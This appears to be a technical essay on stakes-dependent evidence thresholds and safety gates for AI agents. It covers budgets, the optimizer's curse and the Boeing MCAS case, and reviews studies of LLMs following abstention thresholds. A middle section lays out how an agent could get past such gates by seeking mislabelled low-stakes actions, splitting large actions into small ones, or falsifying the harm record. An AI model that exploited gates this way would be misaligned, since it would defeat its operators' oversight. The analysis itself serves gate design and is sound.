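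Beckstead and Thomas prove in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory of choice under risk has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, giving up any sure benefit for a tiny chance of an enormous gain. It may be timid, sometimes passing up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow A to be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Bounded utility makes a theory timid. An agent that acts on behalf of many people faces a further difficulty. Millner shows that a society's total welfare can have no lower limit even if each person's utility has one, because the most risk-averse people can dominate the total.

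### Judging severity by its worst cases

A company could instead set δ from a high quantile of severity, such as the level that 99% of harms stay within. For the old file that level is €1, because exactly 99% of mistakes cost no more than that. A quantile ignores the size of any harm above it, so the agent would choose a δ of 1%, as if the contract didn't exist. At the 99.1% quantile, the severity is €1 million and δ falls to one in 100 million.

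An agent can also get around a quantile limit by splitting a risk. Suppose each of ten files has a 0.5% chance of costing €1 million and otherwise costs €1. The 99% quantile of each file's cost is €1, but the chance that at least one file causes the large loss is about 5%.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For the file it is €1 million, so δ would be 100 times smaller than necessary. The extra checks cost about five cents. Nagaraj and Lee compared the two measures in a simulation of customer-service agents, with a limit of $2,500 on financial loss. Without safeguards, the 99% quantile was about $17,000 and the CVaR about $166,000. As they added human review and ways to reverse actions, the quantile eventually met the limit, but the CVaR never did. The agents could still make irreversible transfers of around $80,000, which no longer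 affected the quantile once they became rare enough. The figures come from invented parameters, but they show that a system can meet a quantile limit and still cause very large losses.

CVaR doesn't solve the problem of infinite expected harm, since the average harm in the worst 1% of cases is then infinite too. It is also hard to estimate. With 1,000 recorded incidents, the estimate uses only the ten worst and leaves out any harm too rare to appear in the record.

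### Ignoring improbable outcomes

An agent could resist Pascal's mugger by treating any outcome below some probability as impossible. According to *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in 1714 to resolve a paradox about a gamble with an infinite expected prize.

The result depends on how finely the agent divides the outcomes. Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some very large number. It is clearly worth playing, but each prize is so improbable that a person who ignores improbable outcomes would ignore all of them. Similarly, if a loss is equally likely to be any whole number of euros up to €1 million, ignoring every loss with a probability below 1 in 100,000 leaves an expected harm of zero. The agent could instead ignore outcomes only until their total probability reaches the cutoff, but Pruss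 objects that this rule doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore.

A cutoff also exposes the company to risks that add up. If the agent ignores a one-in-a-million chance of disaster in each of a million independent actions, the chance of at least one disaster is about 63%. Kosonen (2024), in *Probability discounting and money pumps*, shows that people who round small probabilities down to zero can be led through a series of trades that leaves them worse off.

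Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* argues more modestly that evidence is often too coarse to give a very unlikely outcome a definite probability, and that this is sometimes a good reason to treat the probability as zero. That is a reasonable answer to a mugger whose only evidence is his own word, but a weaker argument for a safety gate, since the calculated probability may be far too low.

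### A bound on severity can fail too

Designers often replace an uncertain severity with an upper bound, but the bound comes from data and may be wrong. Suppose the gate certifies that an email does harm with probability at most 0.1%, and a separate study finds that such harms cost at most €20,000 on average. Together they limit the expected loss to €20 per email. If the gate's certificate has a δ of 0.01% and the study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the €20 limit can fail with probability up to 5.01%, so a smaller δ would barely help. In general, if η is the failure probability of the severity bound, the combined guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ − η, whether or not the two errors are independent.

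It is hard to make η small. A €1 billion harm that occurs in one incident in 100,000 adds €10,000 to the average harm per incident, but 1,000 recorded incidents have a 99% chance of not including one. The company therefore can't bound the average from its records without assuming something about the largest possible harm.

A real limit on the agent's powers can justify that assumption. If no incident can cost more than €5 million, Hoeffding's margin for 1,000 incidents at η = 5% is about €194,000, even if every recorded incident was trivial. If the agent's permissions limit the loss per incident to €20,000, the margin falls to about €770. But such a limit applies only to some kinds of harm. A spending limit, for example, does not limit the harm from a leaked customer list.

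### When to investigate severity first

The agent could find out whether the old file is a contract before it investigates whether anyone needs it. If it knew the severity, it would use a δ of 1% for ordinary files and one in 100 million for contracts. Its average total cost would fall from about 15 cents to 6 cents. In general, learning the exact severity saves

c × (ln E[H] − E[ln H])

so the agent should look it up first if that costs less than nine cents. The saving grows with the price of evidence and with the spread of possible harms. If every wrong deletion cost about €10,000, there would be nothing to gain.

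The lookup is worth far more when the agent can't reach the δ it needs. Suppose deleting the file earns €5, but the available checks can't reduce the chance of error below 0.1%. Without the lookup, the expected loss is €10, so the agent should leave the file alone. If the agent can first confirm that the file is ordinary, the expected loss falls to a tenth of a cent, and it can delete the file. Since 99 files in 100 are ordinary, the lookup is worth almost €5.

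An unreliable lookup saves less. If it misclassifies one contract in 100 as an ordinary file, a file it labels ordinary still has an expected severity of about €100. The agent then needs a δ of about 0.01% instead of 1%, and the nine-cent saving shrinks by half.

### When severity and probability are correlated

So far, we have assumed that the agent is equally likely to make a mistake about a contract and about an ordinary file. But contracts may be older and leave fewer traces in the access log. If the agent is ten times as likely to wrongly conclude that nobody needs a file when that file is a contract, contracts make up about 9% of its mistakes instead of 1%. The average mistake then costs about €92,000, and δ should be nine times smaller. The schedule should therefore use the expected severity of the agent's mistakes, E[H | mistake], which can differ greatly from the average severity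 over all files.

An attacker can create the same correlation. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, an attack made harmful actions more likely, harder to recover from, and able to reach more accounts or records. Multiplying the separate averages gave an expected loss of $838 per customer session, but the true figure was $1,775, 2.12 times as much. Attacks occurred in 3% of sessions but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%.

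The correlation can also make mistakes less harmful. If staff document their contracts more carefully than other files, the agent will make fewer mistakes about them, and the average over all files will overstate the harm. If future mistakes resemble past ones, records of past incidents avoid some of this difficulty because they show how much harm mistakes did. The company has no such record when an attacker has just found a new way in.

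## How agents can exploit actions labelled low-stakes

An agent that compares many plans and takes the best one the gate allows can choose mislabelled plans far more often than it would by chance. The calculations so far assume that the agent's choices are unrelated to labelling mistakes. In that case, if staff mislabel one action in 1,000, about one in 1,000 of the actions the agent takes will be more dangerous than labelled.

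An agent can exploit a wrong label without intending to. Suppose the company trains its agent by rewarding finished tasks. A plan that the gate blocks gets no reward, so training makes the plans that pass more common, including those that pass only because an action is wrongly labelled low-stakes. This can happen even if the agent doesn't know that the label is wrong or that there is a gate. An agent that wanted to get past the gate could also look for wrong labels deliberately.

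### Searching for the best plan

Suppose the agent considers 1,000 ways to free up storage. Of these, 900 are harmless and earn up to €50 each. The other 100 could destroy the €5 million database, and each earns more than €50 because live data take up more space. A classifier labels all the harmless plans correctly but labels 2% of the dangerous ones, two on average, as low-stakes.

The agent is far more likely to pick a wrongly labelled plan than a random sample of the low-stakes labels would suggest. Only about 0.2% of those labels are wrong, but the chance that at least one dangerous plan has a low-stakes label is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Any such plan pays better than every harmless plan, so the agent picks one whenever one exists. As calculated earlier, wrong labels can cost up to €200,000 times the probability that the chosen action has one. That is about €440 if the action is drawn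 at random from those labelled low-stakes, and about €173,000 if the agent chooses it.

The chance of at least one such mistake depends on how many dangerous plans the agent considers.

| Share of dangerous plans that the classifier misses | 10 dangerous plans | 100 dangerous plans | 1,000 dangerous plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |

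These figures assume that the classifier's misses are independent. If it classified all 100 plans the same way, it would miss all of them or none, and the chance would fall to 2%. The figures also assume that the dangerous plans offer the highest rewards. If their rewards were no higher than those of the other plans, the agent would pick a mislabelled one only about 0.2% of the time. The problem is therefore worst when more dangerous actions bring higher rewards, as in the exploding bandit experiment.

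Zhang and colleagues warn that their statistical bound limits the average harm of all the actions their gate would admit, but not of a smaller set chosen from them, which may contain most of the harmful ones. To cover the actions an agent actually takes, they apply the bound to the output of the whole system, including the agent's choices. This is sound, but the resulting certificate covers only one version of the agent. If the company calibrates its gate on an agent that considers 10 dangerous plans per task and then installs one that considers 100, the chance of a mislabelled choice rises from 18% to 87%, even though the classifier hasn't changed.

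Another remedy is to check the chosen plan again with evidence that wasn't used to choose it. Seldonian algorithms do this by holding back data for a safety test. If a second classifier also misses 2% of dangerous plans, independently of the first, the chance that a dangerous plan gets through falls from 87% to about 1.7%. But if the agent can submit its next-best plan after each refusal, it is searching for a plan that both classifiers miss, and the chance rises to about 4%. The gate should limit the number of attempts or require more evidence after each one.

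### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that a person who picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased, because the chosen option's estimate tends to be too high.

For example, suppose three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 on average, which is also the expected disappointment. With 100 options it would be about 2.5. The effect is smaller when one option is clearly better than the rest. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the three true values are one unit apart, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22.

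An agent that prefers plans with low estimated harm will tend to choose plans whose harm it has underestimated. Suppose it has 100 equally harmful plans, and its estimates of harm are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The lowest estimate will usually be about 300 times too low. The schedule δ = c/H would then allow that plan a failure probability about 300 times too high.

Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to adjust each estimate before choosing, which they describe as disciplined scepticism. The adjustment moves an estimate towards the usual value for options of that kind, and further when estimates are less reliable. If the agent estimates a plan's harm at €50, but similar plans typically risk €5,000, the adjusted figure might be €500. This assumes that estimates typically miss the true harm by the same factor as the true harm of such plans differs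 from €5,000.

The adjustment relies on knowing how large the errors usually are, but a long search tends to find unusually large ones. If one tool's label is wrong by a factor of 100,000, every plan that uses the tool will look safe, and the adjustment will correct only part of the error.

Bengio and colleagues avoid the selection problem in theory, because their bound covers every step and every possible action at once. An agent can search through any number of actions without finding one that breaks the bound, provided the true theory is in the ambiguity set. But a practical gate would have to approximate the bound with a trained model, which would make mistakes. Bengio and colleagues say that ensuring the agent hasn't learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator is an open problem.

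### Splitting a large action into small ones

An agent can also take a large risk while labelling every action accurately, by dividing one action into many. Under δ = c/H, each action has an expected loss of at most c, which is €2 in the running example. The agent can therefore accept an expected loss of up to €2 if it deletes the database in one step, but up to €200 if it deletes 100 tables worth €50,000 each, because the limit applies to each table separately.

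If the 100 tables were unrelated and the agent investigated each one separately, €2 per table would be the right balance between the cost of evidence and the risk. The agent would also spend about €2,000 on checks, so it would have no reason to split the job. But if all 100 deletions depend on the same question, such as whether any program still uses the database, the agent needs to answer it only once, at a δ of 0.004% instead of 0.00004%. It saves about €9 on checks and makes the loss of the whole database 100 times more likely.

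Smaller pieces make this worse, because the schedule doesn't require any evidence for an action with less than €2 at stake. If the agent deleted the database in five million pieces worth €1 each, it would never have to check anything.

Hill's governor can make the same mistake. He accepts the small bet on the urn but rejects the large one, in which the possible gain and loss are both 1,000 times bigger. If someone offers him 1,000 copies of the small bet, one at a time and all on the same draw, he could accept each one and end up with the equivalent of the large bet he rejected.

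1,000 × $10,000 = $10 million if the ball is blue

1,000 × $1 million = $1 billion if the ball is red

The copies add up to exactly the large bet. If the governor judges each copy by its own worst outcome, as in the main version of Hill's rule, he accepts all of them and so takes the bet he had rejected.

The copies add up this way because they all depend on the same ball. If each copy had its own draw, with the ball returned each time, the governor would usually lose on only about ten copies, even if 10,000 of the million balls were red. He would lose about $10 million on those and win back $9.9 million on the others. He would be very unlikely to lose close to $1 billion.

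To avoid the mistake, the governor can judge each new copy together with the copies he already holds. In Hill's extended version of the example, the governor ignores his advisers whenever he could lose more than $10 million. If he trusts them up to that point, he accepts ten copies and refuses the eleventh. Similarly, a gate can treat the hundredth deletion from a database as part of one large deletion.

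### Labels that go out of date

A label that was correct when written can later become wrong. For example, a test database may go into live use, or an update may give an editing tool access to new files. In the well-documented case of the Boeing 737 MAX, a system kept its original hazard class after it was changed.

The 737 MAX's engines were larger than its predecessor's and tended to push the nose up further when it was already high. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS activated when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

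The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reports that Boeing identified two hazards in normal flight from MCAS activating when it shouldn't. Boeing classed both as "major", including the one in which MCAS moved the stabiliser as far as it could. That class meant that the failure should be rare and could make the aircraft harder to control, reduce its backup systems or add to the pilots' workload. In the FAA's current guidance, a major failure may happen 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Like a δ schedule, these classes determine how much protection and proof a system needs.

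Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed. In March 2016 it decided to extend the system to improve the aircraft's behaviour near a stall at low speed. The FAA later convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from NASA and ten aviation authorities, to examine the certification. In the covering letter to JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the panel's chair says MCAS went from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

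Boeing reassessed the hazard after the change. Pilots tested the failure in a motion simulator, and Boeing kept the class at "major". But in the simulator tests that the NTSB examined, Boeing moved the stabiliser directly and did not simulate a cause, such as a faulty sensor. In a real aircraft, a faulty sensor can also set off warnings that the airspeed and altitude readings disagree, and a device that shakes the control column to warn of a stall, but the tests included none of these. Boeing also assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem and act immediately.

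In October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Its left sensor had shown an angle about 20 degrees higher than the right one. In the last minutes of the flight, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor failure, killing 157 people. The NTSB found that the crews on both flights, and on the Lion Air plane's previous flight, did not respond as Boeing had assumed.

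JATR found that the certification process for changed aircraft worked for individual changes but did not deal adequately with their cumulative effects, how systems interact or how people respond. Shepardson and Freed (2019), in *FAA failed to properly review 737 MAX jet anti-stall system*, quote the panel's finding that the documents submitted to the FAA did not evaluate MCAS as "a complete and integrated function". AVweb's *Review Panel* reports that the FAA was also found to know too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

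Boeing later wrote a document explaining how its hazard assessments for the whole aircraft and for individual systems fit together. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), the board reviewed and accepted this analysis. A summary of the wider review by the FAA (2022) lists several safety issues, including MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser.

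Unlike MCAS, an agent might search for a wrong label. A tool that has gained new powers since staff labelled it can do more than other tools with the same label, so an agent looking for the most effective action labelled low-stakes will tend to find it. The MCAS case also suggests that repeating an old test after a change isn't enough if the test leaves out what matters. For example, when the company updates an editing tool, it should check not only that the tool still edits files correctly, but also what it can now reach and who would notice a mistake.

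Regular reviews can't keep labels accurate enough for the strictest standards. If 1% of low-stakes labels went out of date each month, the company would have to recheck every label about every 43 minutes to keep the chance that a given label is stale below 1 in 100,000. It is more practical to have a label expire automatically when the tool's code, its permissions or the data it can reach change. Zhang and colleagues suggest recalibrating a gate when its recorded results drift outside a set range. This works for common mistakes but not for rare disasters, which appear in the record only after they have happened.

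### A failure budget for many actions

To limit the total risk from many actions, a designer can give them a shared failure budget. The simplest version uses the union bound (Boole's inequality), which says that the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. If 100 actions share a total failure probability of 1%, each can have a δ of 0.01%. Dividing δ by 100 adds only c·ln 100, or about €9, to the cost of evidence for each action.

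The shares of risk don't have to be equal. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (Ono, Williams and Blackmore, 2014) describes a planner for aircraft and spacecraft that divides a total permitted risk among the parts of a plan. In one example, the passengers of a small automated aircraft want at most a 1% chance of missing their goals and at most a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Some earlier planners split the risk equally among constraints. Ono and Williams had introduced a more flexible method, risk allocation, which gives more risk to the parts of a route where a smaller safety margin saves the most time or fuel.

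*Covariance Steering with Optimal Risk Allocation* (Pilipovsky and Tsiotras, 2020) applies the method to two spacecraft about to dock. Its algorithm starts with a workable division of the risk and finds the best way to steer. It then takes risk from constraints that aren't using all of their share, gives it to those at their limit, and repeats. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (Dai, Schaffert and colleagues, 2018) does something similar for robot arms, but moves the spare risk to constraints that exceed their share, which helps the planner find a workable route in the first place.

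These allocation formulas don't include severity, so all failures within one budget count equally, whether the robot brushes against a curtain or hits a person. The aircraft's passengers can express severity only by setting a separate budget for each kind of failure.

### Counting the budget in expected harm

The same is true for the company if its budget limits the total probability of failure. Let action i have a failure probability δᵢ, and let the evidence for it cost cᵢ·ln(1/δᵢ). The company wants to spend as little as possible on evidence while the sum of the δᵢ stays within a total Δ. Raising δᵢ slightly saves cᵢ/δᵢ for each unit of the budget it uses. If this saving were larger for one action than for another, the company could save money by moving some of the budget to the first. At the cheapest division, the saving must therefore be the same for every action, which gives

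δᵢ = Δ × cᵢ / C

where C is the sum of all the cᵢ. An action gets a larger δ if its evidence is expensive, but the harm it could do makes no difference.

Now suppose the budget limits expected harm instead, so that the sum of δᵢHᵢ must stay within an amount L. A unit of δᵢ then uses Hᵢ units of the budget, and the saving per unit is cᵢ/(δᵢHᵢ). Setting this equal for all actions gives

δᵢ = (L / C) × cᵢ / Hᵢ

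Each action's failure probability is now proportional to the cost of its evidence divided by its harm. The table compares the two budgets for the company's three actions, with c set at €2 for each.

| Action | δ with a total failure probability of 0.03% | Expected loss | δ with a total expected harm of €6 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a file | 0.01% | €0.005 | 4% | €2 |
| Email customers | 0.01% | €2 | 0.01% | €2 |
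| Delete the database | 0.01% | €500 | 0.00004% | €2 |

The evidence costs about €55 with the first budget and €54 with the second, but the expected loss falls from €502 to €6.

The second budget produces the original schedule, δ = c/H, because L happens to equal C. The schedule therefore works like a budget that grows by c with every action, so an agent that splits the job into 100 pieces gets a budget of €200. If the company fixes the budget at €2 for the whole job, each table's share is two cents and its δ is 0.00004%. That is the same δ as for deleting the database in one step, so the agent gains nothing by splitting the job.

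### What a budget can't do

Zhang and colleagues describe a budget of this kind for agents. A ledger adds up the estimated harm of every action that runs unsupervised, and the gate stops any action that would take the total over the limit. They prove that the expected harm from these actions stays within the limit if the estimate for each action is never lower than its true expected harm, given what is known when the gate decides. Estimates that are only right on average don't guarantee this. In their simulation, the budget did not reduce harm.

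This condition is hard to meet because an agent that looks for actions with low charges will favour those that the ledger undercharges. If the database is wrongly labelled as a spare copy, the ledger charges €2 for deleting it, although the expected loss could be as high as €200,000. A budget therefore protects against splitting but not against wrong labels.

The company must also decide which actions share a budget. If each session or agent has its own, a large job can still be split among them, so the budget should be attached to whatever is at risk, such as the database. If the budget has to last for an unknown number of actions, the designer can give action t a share of 1/(t(t + 1)), so that the first action gets half, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth. These shares never add up to more than the whole budget. However, the thousandth action gets only about a millionth of it, which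 adds roughly €28 to the cost of that action's evidence. Renewing the budget every month avoids this, but an agent could then spread one large job over several months.

A strict limit on the agent's total activity is easier to enforce, because it doesn't depend on estimated probabilities. If the bank refuses any single payment above €500, the agent can still send €50,000 in 100 payments. A monthly limit of €2,000 prevents that, however the agent divides the money. But it also blocks urgent payments once the agent has reached the limit.

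### Grouping linked actions

A gate that adds actions together needs a rule for grouping them. The examples of the tables and the urn suggest grouping actions whose success depends on the same uncertain fact. The gate can then set δ from the group's combined loss and charge the budget once. This is also more accurate than the union bound, which would count one shared mistake 100 times.

It may be unclear which facts an action depends on, so the gate has to group actions using signs such as a shared target, source of evidence or instruction. The agent can still split a job between groups if they are too narrow, but if they are too wide, every edit is grouped with the deletion and needs the same evidence. A company could start by grouping all changes to the same database or folder over a month.

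Actions that affect different things can be harmful in combination. An agent might copy customers' names to one file and their purchases to another, then share both with a supplier who can match them. Each file might not be sensitive by itself, so a gate that adds up the harm of each action would get a total close to zero. To catch this, the gate has to examine the combined result of the actions. JATR similarly recommended that regulators assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft.

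### Checks on low-stakes actions

Since some low-stakes labels will be wrong, the company can require a minimum check for every action. If it lowers the δ for edits from 4% to 0.1%, the extra evidence costs about €7 per edit, but fewer ordinary mistakes save about €2. For an edit that would destroy the database, the possible expected loss falls from €200,000 to €5,000. The stricter check is worth its cost if more than about one edit in 36,000 would destroy the database but is labelled low-stakes. A high default for new tools helps in the same way, and should also apply to a tool whose label has expired.

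Random audits can find wrong labels that nobody suspected. They give a fair estimate of how common the errors are, as long as staff sample from the actions the agent chose, not all those it could have chosen. In the storage example, the error rate is 0.2% among all plans labelled low-stakes, but 87% among the plans the agent picks. Audits are much less useful for stopping a single disaster. If staff check 1% of low-stakes actions before they run, a dangerous one has a 99% chance of going unchecked. The agent would have to take 69 dangerous actions before staff had an even chance of catching at least one.

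Staff can improve these odds by also checking the low-stakes actions with unusually large expected gains. In the storage example, the mislabelled plans have larger gains than all the harmless ones, so checking the ten plans with the largest gains would normally find every mistake. This check depends on an honest estimate of the gains. It also becomes less effective if the company uses the results to train the agent, because training then favours dangerous plans that the audits miss.

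An agent should have no influence over how its actions are labelled. If it writes the description that the classifier reads, training can favour descriptions that sound harmless. The gate can instead read the permissions, the size of the database and the list of programs connected to it directly from the systems that hold them, and the agent's account should not be able to change these records. The agent can still choose actions that are already mislabelled as low-stakes, but it can't create new labelling errors.

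The record of past harm needs the same protection, because the gate learns from it. Bengio and colleagues consider two theories, one that predicts when harm will occur and one that predicts when the record will show harm. Their predictions are identical as long as the record is accurate, so a gate that relied on the most likely theory might use the second and allow an action that falsified the record. With a small enough α, the ambiguity set will very probably contain both theories until the record first becomes inaccurate. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the gate can then block the first attempt. After a successful attempt, however, the false data would count as evidence for the second theory.

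## Tests of stakes-dependent thresholds in AI agents

Most current agents run on large language models. To apply a stakes-dependent threshold, a company can tell the model how serious a mistake would be and rely on it to be more careful, or build a gate outside the model that enforces the threshold regardless of the model's choice. Researchers have tested both designs, mostly with exam-style questions and simulated tasks. Two AI companies have also published error rates for gates in their own products.

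### Telling the model the stakes

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed a simple way to state the stakes in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Each question comes with a confidence target t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is three points at t = 75% and nine at t = 90%. A model with confidence c gains on average by answering if

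c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which is true exactly when c is above t. This is the break-even rule again, with the penalty equal to H/B, the loss divided by the benefit. That ratio is 400 for the company's email, so t is 99.75%. For the deletion, t is 99.999%.

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to penalties of this kind. The test, RiskEval, covered ten models, including GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). Each prompt set a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and zero points for abstaining, and the model had to state its confidence. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident.

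The models kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. Their stated confidence hardly changed either, which is correct, because a penalty doesn't make an answer more or less likely to be right. Their mistake was in deciding whether to answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 50%, while a penalty of 10 requires 91% confidence to justify answering. At penalties of 10 or more, its choice to answer or abstain matched what its stated confidence called for in only 19% of cases. An extra instruction to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference to any of the models.

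In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found a stronger response. They asked four models 1,000 four-option factual questions and measured each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the options. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted which ones far better than question difficulty did. It was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%. For Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model, that point was about 38%.

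To test whether confidence causes Gemma to answer or abstain, Kumaran and colleagues changed the model's internal activity. They took its average activity on 25 high-confidence questions, subtracted the average on 25 low-confidence ones, and then added or subtracted this difference as Gemma processed new questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions under the strongest push towards low confidence and on 7% under the strongest push towards high confidence. They estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from shifts in confidence and a quarter from a change in how Gemma used its confidence.

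Finally, they told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0 to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold, but the models didn't switch from answering to abstaining at the point where the threshold passed their confidence. When GPT-4o was 80% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, although a blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time. Gemma instead gave its own confidence too little weight compared with the threshold. Because Gemma had mostly ignored the threshold in the prompt written for GPT-4o, the researchers generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The result for Gemma therefore shows what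 a well-chosen prompt can achieve.

In Moon's own experiments, the models hardly responded to the confidence threshold, which Moon stated in the prompt as a percentage. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models, taken from different stages of training. In half of the prompts, Moon also told the model to reply with only its answer or "I abstain".

| Threshold in the prompt | Abstention without the added line | Abstention with the added line |
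|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention slightly, with or without the line. Without the line, the models' responses were inconsistent on 13.5% of questions on average. For example, a model would decline to answer at one threshold but answer at a stricter one. A company that tested its agent by counting refusals could easily mistake the effect of the added line for sensitivity to the stakes.

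In another test, Moon told the models how likely an answer was to be right, so they only had to compare that probability with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when these two had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased abstention by only about three points.

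All three studies found that models don't reliably make the decisions that a stated threshold or penalty calls for, but they differ on whether stating it has any effect. The wording of the prompts may be one reason. Kumaran and colleagues spelled out each step of the decision and allowed only a single digit as a reply, whereas in RiskEval the models had to work out the threshold from the penalty. That can't be the whole explanation, because Moon's prompts stated the threshold directly. Model size may also matter. Moon notes that four frontier models tested by Kalai and colleagues abstained more as the threshold rose, though at thresholds of 75% and 90% all four would have scored better by never answering.

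Newer models may do better, since those in RiskEval and in the work of Kumaran and colleagues date from 2025 or earlier. But apart from a threshold of 100%, which no confidence can exceed, none of the three studies tested a threshold above about 99%, and even the company's email needs a higher one than that.

### Separating the judgement from the decision

A model can judge a question correctly and still act against that judgement. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) asked 12 models to advise a client on questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as whether a share price will be higher in ten trading days. The models made a prediction in 6.5% of cases when given only the question and in 54% when also given a professional-looking panel of market indicators, although the probabilities they stated barely changed. In a separate comparison, a panel of invented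 figures had about the same effect as a real one. Results varied widely between models, and four never made a prediction whatever the panel contained.

Aggarwal didn't vary the stakes, but the result matters for a δ schedule, which makes an agent collect more evidence before a dangerous action. If the extra evidence is worthless but looks authoritative, it could make the agent more willing to act. The models did much better when Aggarwal first asked them whether the question could be answered at all. They called it unanswerable 90% of the time, and then made a prediction in only 0.4% of those cases.

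A designer can also take the decision to abstain away from the model. Wang and colleagues did this by treating every answer as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was below the break-even value. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models, but none scored better than a program that always abstains. On the scale they used, always abstaining scores 0 and always being wrong scores close to −1. GPT-5-nano rose from −0.69 to almost 0, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose only from −0.78 to −0.46, because it stated an average confidence of 85% although most of its answers were wrong.

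The external threshold discards good answers when a model's stated confidence is too low. On school mathematics, GPT-5-nano got nearly every question right but stated an average confidence of only 81%, so the threshold slightly lowered its score.

Moon corrected each model's confidence before applying the threshold. The model first answered a question and then, in a new conversation, judged whether the answer was right. Moon used questions with known answers to convert these judgements into realistic probabilities. At a threshold of 50%, the models answered 46% of questions and got 71% of those right. At 75% they answered 17% and got 82% of those right, and at 90% they answered 4% and got 89% of those right. The method clearly beat the prompt with the added line at the 50% threshold, but the difference was small or uncertain at the stricter ones.

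The correction did not always work on new questions. When Moon calibrated it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the models answered 29% of questions at a threshold of 75% and scored worse than if they had answered none. A company that calibrates its gate on file edits could have the same problem with deletions, for which it has far fewer examples.

Training the model to follow thresholds only partly worked. Moon trained one of the small models with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at 30%, a looser threshold that it hadn't seen in training. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt, both versions answered more than 90% of questions at a threshold of 75%. An external gate is safer in this respect because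 the prompt can't change its threshold, though it could still affect the confidence that the gate relies on.

All of these tests concern single answers, whereas an agent takes many steps that depend on one another. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that accurate confidence at each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task. For example, if each of ten steps has a 99% chance of being right, the whole task succeeds about 90% of the time if the errors are independent, but 99% of the time if they always occur together. In its experiments with four models and tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Lin and colleagues also found overconfidence late in tasks, which didn't show up when they averaged over all steps.

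### A simulated gate for whole tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested their gate, CASEL, on whole tasks, but only in a simulation. For each tool call, the gate estimates the probability of failure and the consequence, on a scale from 0 to 1. It can let the call run, have another program verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated environment where mistakes do no damage) or ask a person to approve it. The gate chooses the option with the lowest total of

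share of errors that remain × probability × consequence + cost of computing + cost of interrupting people

The gate can use a sandbox only for reversible changes, and can refer a change to a person only if it is irreversible and has an estimated consequence of at least 0.55. With the simulation's settings, a call with a 20% chance of failure runs unsupervised if its consequence is 0.05. A reversible change with a consequence of 0.4 goes to the sandbox, and an irreversible one with a consequence of 0.8 goes to a person.

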